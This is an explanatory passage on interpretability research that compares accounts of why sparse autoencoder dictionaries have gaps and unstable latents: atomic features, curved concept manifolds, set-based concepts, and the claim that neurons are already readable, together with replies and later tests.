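8. For a causal claim, change the concept and leave everything else as it is, for example by rewriting headlines. For a claim about a model's internals, intervene on the activations or look for independent evidence, such as the mistranslated examples in the training data of Opus 4.6.

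## Whether the fault lies in the training or in the idea of one direction per concept

Researchers disagree about why dictionaries have gaps, mixtures and unstable latents. Some think that a network's features really are directions and that current training misses many of them. Others think that many concepts vary along a curve or surface, so no single direction could stand for one. It is also possible that networks divide the world differently from human language, in which case even a perfect list of a network's variables would not read like a list of concepts. Each explanation could be true of some concepts, and each leads to different expectations:

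| Main problem | Effect of better training | Result of a second run | What a good label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misses real directions | Recovers more of them | The same common latents | One latent |
| Concepts are curved | Covers each curve better, but never with one latent | Often a different division of the same curve | A group of latents |
| The network's variables don't match human concepts | Gives cleaner latents that still lack a familiar name | The same nameless latents | A pattern that people have no word for |

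### Features as atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues state the first explanation precisely. They assume that the representation of any input x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the directions a are fixed, the strengths z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. No sparse combination of the directions may come close to cancelling out:

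‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

A is the table of all the directions, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This condition ensures that each representation has only one sparse description. If two descriptions z and z′ gave the same representation, then A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries, the condition implies that z − z′ would be zero too.

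The directions are atomic in the sense that no other dictionary describes the inputs as efficiently. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with a lower maximum number of active directions. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some inputs.

"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition, because every set of K features has to occur together, with freely varying strengths. In the example with three colours and three shapes, nine latents for combinations could replace six separate ones because every feature had a strength of 1. If blue has a strength of 2 and square has 1, a latent that points halfway between them reconstructs both at 1.5, with a squared error of 0.5, so varying strengths favour separate latents. But the example still doesn't meet the condition,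 because nothing in it is both red and blue. A child feature that never occurs without its parent doesn't meet it either, which is why an SAE with absorption could reconstruct everything exactly with fewer active latents. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't cover two of the situations in which SAEs are known to go wrong.

Peng and colleagues have a separate result, with a version for hierarchies, about SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. They illustrate it with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and could invent the word "sidewalktree" for both. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word that removes the sidewalk. They would then have as many words as if they had used "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer. A limited vocabulary therefore works best when it consists of existing words for the things its user meets most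 often.

This is why Peng and colleagues expect latents to persist across widths and training texts, as many did in their tests on two embedding models. They also predict that a general latent lost through splitting returns once the SAE is wide enough. This second prediction is the more informative test, because under the usual account of splitting, latents should keep getting narrower as the SAE widens. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest widths, about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

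The proof applies to SAEs whose loss is close to the best possible, but it doesn't show that training achieves such a loss. Artificial data suggest that training sometimes produces a bad dictionary even when every feature is a direction. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with equally common features, BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none of the features, although they could have represented the correct dictionary. The tests on embedding models support the theory, but they don't show that atoms account for everything in a language model.

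### Days of the week on a circle

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are curved. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions on which a model's activations seem to lie. The days of the week are a well-known example. Some networks represent them in a plane, so that rotating an activation turns each day into the next, according to *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast page about the researcher Lee Sharkey.

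A simplified calculation shows what an SAE might do with such a circle. Let the circle have a radius of 1, with the seven days 51.4° apart and Monday at 0°. Suppose the SAE has three latents for days, of which only one may fire at a time. A latent whose direction is at an angle φ to a day reconstructs that day with a squared error of sin²φ. One run might divide the days like this:

| Days covered | Direction of the latent | Squared error for each day |
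|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 25.7° | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Wednesday, Thursday | 128.6° | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Friday, Saturday, Sunday | 257.1° | 0.61, 0, 0.61 |

The average error is 0.28. Each latent covers an arc, and none represents the day of the week as a whole or a single day such as Wednesday. A labelling model could still give the last latent the plausible name "weekend".

Another run might group Tuesday with Wednesday, Thursday with Friday, and Saturday with Sunday and Monday. This is the first arrangement turned by one day, so the average error is the same. No latent in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.62 with any latent in the other. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the two runs would share none of these latents, although both have learned the same plane equally well. If the second run's arrangement were the first turned by two days instead of one, all three latents would count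 as shared.

In real text, some days are more common than others, which could determine where the SAE divides the circle. If Saturday is the most common day, the loss is lowest when Saturday lies in the middle of the three-day arc, where its error is zero. Different runs might then learn the same latents, but these would still represent arcs rather than single days. Persistence across widths can be misleading too. A wider SAE might have one latent per day, and its latent for Monday would have a similarity of 0.90 with the old latent for Monday and Tuesday. With a threshold of 0.7, the old latent would seem to have survived, although it has split.

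Steering also becomes difficult. To change Wednesday into Thursday, a user might turn up the latent that covers both. This pushes the activation off the circle and towards 128.6°, halfway between the two days, and turning the latent up further never moves it past that angle. One vector does lead from Wednesday to Thursday, but a different one leads from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector moves every day to the next.

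### What the experiments on curved concepts found

Bhalla and colleagues first checked that such shapes exist in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one variable, such as the day, a person's age, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. The days formed a cycle. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue changed around the bowl and lightness formed another dimension. In each case, nearby points had similar meanings.

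They then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's answers changed smoothly and predictably, including when it named colours from their codes or described temperatures in words. This shows the model uses what these activations represent, but it is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters. Moving between two separate directions could also change the answers smoothly.

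An SAE can represent a curved concept in two ways. With subspace capture, the same few latents fire for every value, and their relative strengths give the position on the curve. With tiling, each latent covers only part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when the shape lies in k dimensions, a group of k latents spans those dimensions, the reconstruction error is low, and any two decoder directions have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle in a plane, this limit is 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing the active latents, but an SAE's encoder uses a simpler one.

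To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues generated 128-dimensional activations from several known shapes and trained SAEs with 512 latents on them. Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE split each shape among latents that it also used for other shapes. With many more, several redundant latents fired at each point and became less specific, which the researchers call dilution. SAEs for language models also mixed capture and tiling, dividing some parts of a curve too finely and covering others several times.

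The shape may still be recoverable from a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which latents fired together and fitted an Ising model, a standard model from physics:

probability of a firing pattern ∝ exp(sum of hᵢsᵢ + sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

In this model, s is 1 for a latent that fires and 0 for one that doesn't, h reflects how often each latent fires, and J is positive for pairs that tend to fire together and negative for pairs that tend not to. In the artificial data, strongly coupled groups matched the known shapes, and decoding each group reproduced its geometry. On language models, the method found both known and new shapes, and similarity between decoder directions was not always enough to find them. But latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable, so Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as the best option only until better ones exist.

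### What curved concepts leave unexplained

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains why dictionaries differ between runs, why steering with one latent is brittle and why labels are often poor. Their explanation of the differences between runs fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different runs lay in roughly the same region. But that region covered about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a few circles would need.

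Poor steering is harder to explain by curvature. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 also steered by adding a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as the SAEs. If curvature were the main obstacle, ReFT-r1 should have scored poorly too. Arad and colleagues also improved steering considerably by choosing different latents from the same SAEs. For those concepts, the choice of direction therefore seems to matter more than the restriction to a straight line.

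An arc would explain why a label is too broad or too narrow, but not why a labelling model described a latent for Dart code as web development instructions. Choosing better latents from the same SAEs also closed most of the detection gap in AxBench.

Absorption doesn't require curved concepts either. "Starts with S" is a yes-or-no property, and in the example with a parent and a child feature, absorption occurred even though each feature was a single direction. SAEs also did worse than linear probes in SynthSAEBench, where every concept was a single direction. Curved concepts probably add to these faults, but they can't be the only cause.

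Good results from linear probes, however, aren't evidence against curvature. When the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. A probe for Wednesday could therefore be perfect even if the model represents all seven days as positions on one curve.

The atomic theory and the curved account aren't fully compatible. If a model placed the months on a circle around zero, January and July would be opposite points, and adding them with positive strengths could give zero, which the definition of atomic directions rules out. A circle shifted away from zero can satisfy the definition, but the uniqueness result would not apply because some atoms would never occur without others from the same circle.

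### When concepts and latents are different sets

Zhang and colleagues describe both a concept and a latent as a set of inputs. The concept is the set of its cases, and the latent is the set of inputs on which it fires. They contrast this with the Platonic view that a concept exists independently of its cases. Since auto-interpretation works from examples, it is closer to the view that a concept is a set. To say that an SAE has learned a concept then means that the two sets match, and they distinguish three degrees of this:

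- Detection requires the latent to fire on every case. A latent that fires on all text detects every concept.
- Separation also requires it not to fire on any other input in the data. The error is the share of inputs that it misses or wrongly includes.
- Approximation requires the two sets to match throughout the activation space, including places where no known text lies. This matters for new data, because a latent can separate familiar texts perfectly and still include an empty region into which new, unrelated texts later fall.

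A group of latents can replace the single latent in each definition, and an input then counts only if the whole group fires. Suppose a course meets on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and the days of the week lie on the circle from the earlier example. One latent can't separate these two days from the rest, because no straight line has only those two on one side. Two latents can, if one fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday and the other fires on every day except Wednesday. Both then fire only on the two course days.

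Curvature can even help here. If a model represented temperature on a straight line, any group of this kind that included both dangerously cold and dangerously hot temperatures would also include the mild ones between them. On a suitable curve, the mild temperatures would lie off the straight line between the two extremes, so a group could exclude them.

Groups also greatly increase the number of possible entries. With 1,000 latents and at most two per concept, there are 500,500 combinations, though many may not correspond to anything useful. A close fit can require many latents. Zhang and colleagues prove that for smooth, rounded regions in r dimensions, the error can shrink at a rate of m^(−2/(r − 1)) as the number of latents, m, grows. Halving this error bound takes twice as many latents in 3 dimensions and 32 times as many in 11. These results show which concepts an SAE could represent,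 but they don't show which ones training will find.

If human concepts and the network's variables are different sets, a latent can look polysemantic simply because no word covers everything it fires on. Hewitt and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, argue that machines have concepts that human vocabulary can't name. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an Alignment Forum essay, similarly argues that a network could be built from atomic variables and many of them could still be hard for people to interpret. So the first diagnosis could be right about the network, and sparse autoencoders could still fail to provide a concept dictionary. Harmful intent may be such a case, since one of Google DeepMind's explanations for its probing result was that the concept isn't a simple combination of a few features.

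Under this view, any set of inputs counts as a concept, so an unfamiliar but coherent pattern can't be distinguished from an arbitrary mixture. Telling them apart requires a description that also predicts new cases and, preferably, the effect on the model's output.

### Cammarata's argument that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, believes that many supposedly arbitrary mixtures are coherent patterns that researchers failed to recognise. His informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, applies this argument to neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. He calls it a working hypothesis. He had previously helped to establish the opposite view at OpenAI.

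Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* to show why neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

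Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix concepts arbitrarily, at least in this kind of image model.

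He gives a preliminary estimate for one language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

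The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings, and he advises against relying on the exact number. Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

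In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer one, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The network hadn't changed, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, different criteria or both.

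### Replies and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that being able to interpret each neuron guarantees a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates his concern with a neuron for pointed objects, which could have a dangerous role when it fires together with a neuron for something unrelated, such as socks.

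Others were more critical. Chris Potts at Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

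The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and predict when they fire. In one test, the researchers kept only the strongest neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the active parts of a Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

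That result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published under a pseudonym, reports a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron were readable, explaining a single token would take more work in the larger models. The test measures only sparsity, so it doesn't settle whether each neuron has one meaning.

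Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata, although a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions would also pass the test.

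### What readable neurons would mean for SAEs

If most neurons have one main job, an important reason for training SAEs becomes weaker. Neurons are part of the model, so using them involves no reconstruction error and no choice of dictionary width, L0 or random seed. Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons they selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but better than keyword or similarity search. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped to find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. SAEs have similar strengths and weaknesses, but neurons need no extra training.

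But readable neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream, where many SAEs are applied. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, each of which adds its own direction to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron responded to only one concept, these directions would have to overlap, and the coordinates of the stream would still have no special meaning. Attention, which moves information between tokens, also writes to the residual stream, and explaining the neurons would not explain what it adds.

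Researchers may therefore need different tools for different parts of a model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam expects to study neurons fairly directly, to break attention down by its weights, and to search the residual stream for whole subspaces instead of single directions. In image models, such a subspace can represent a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.
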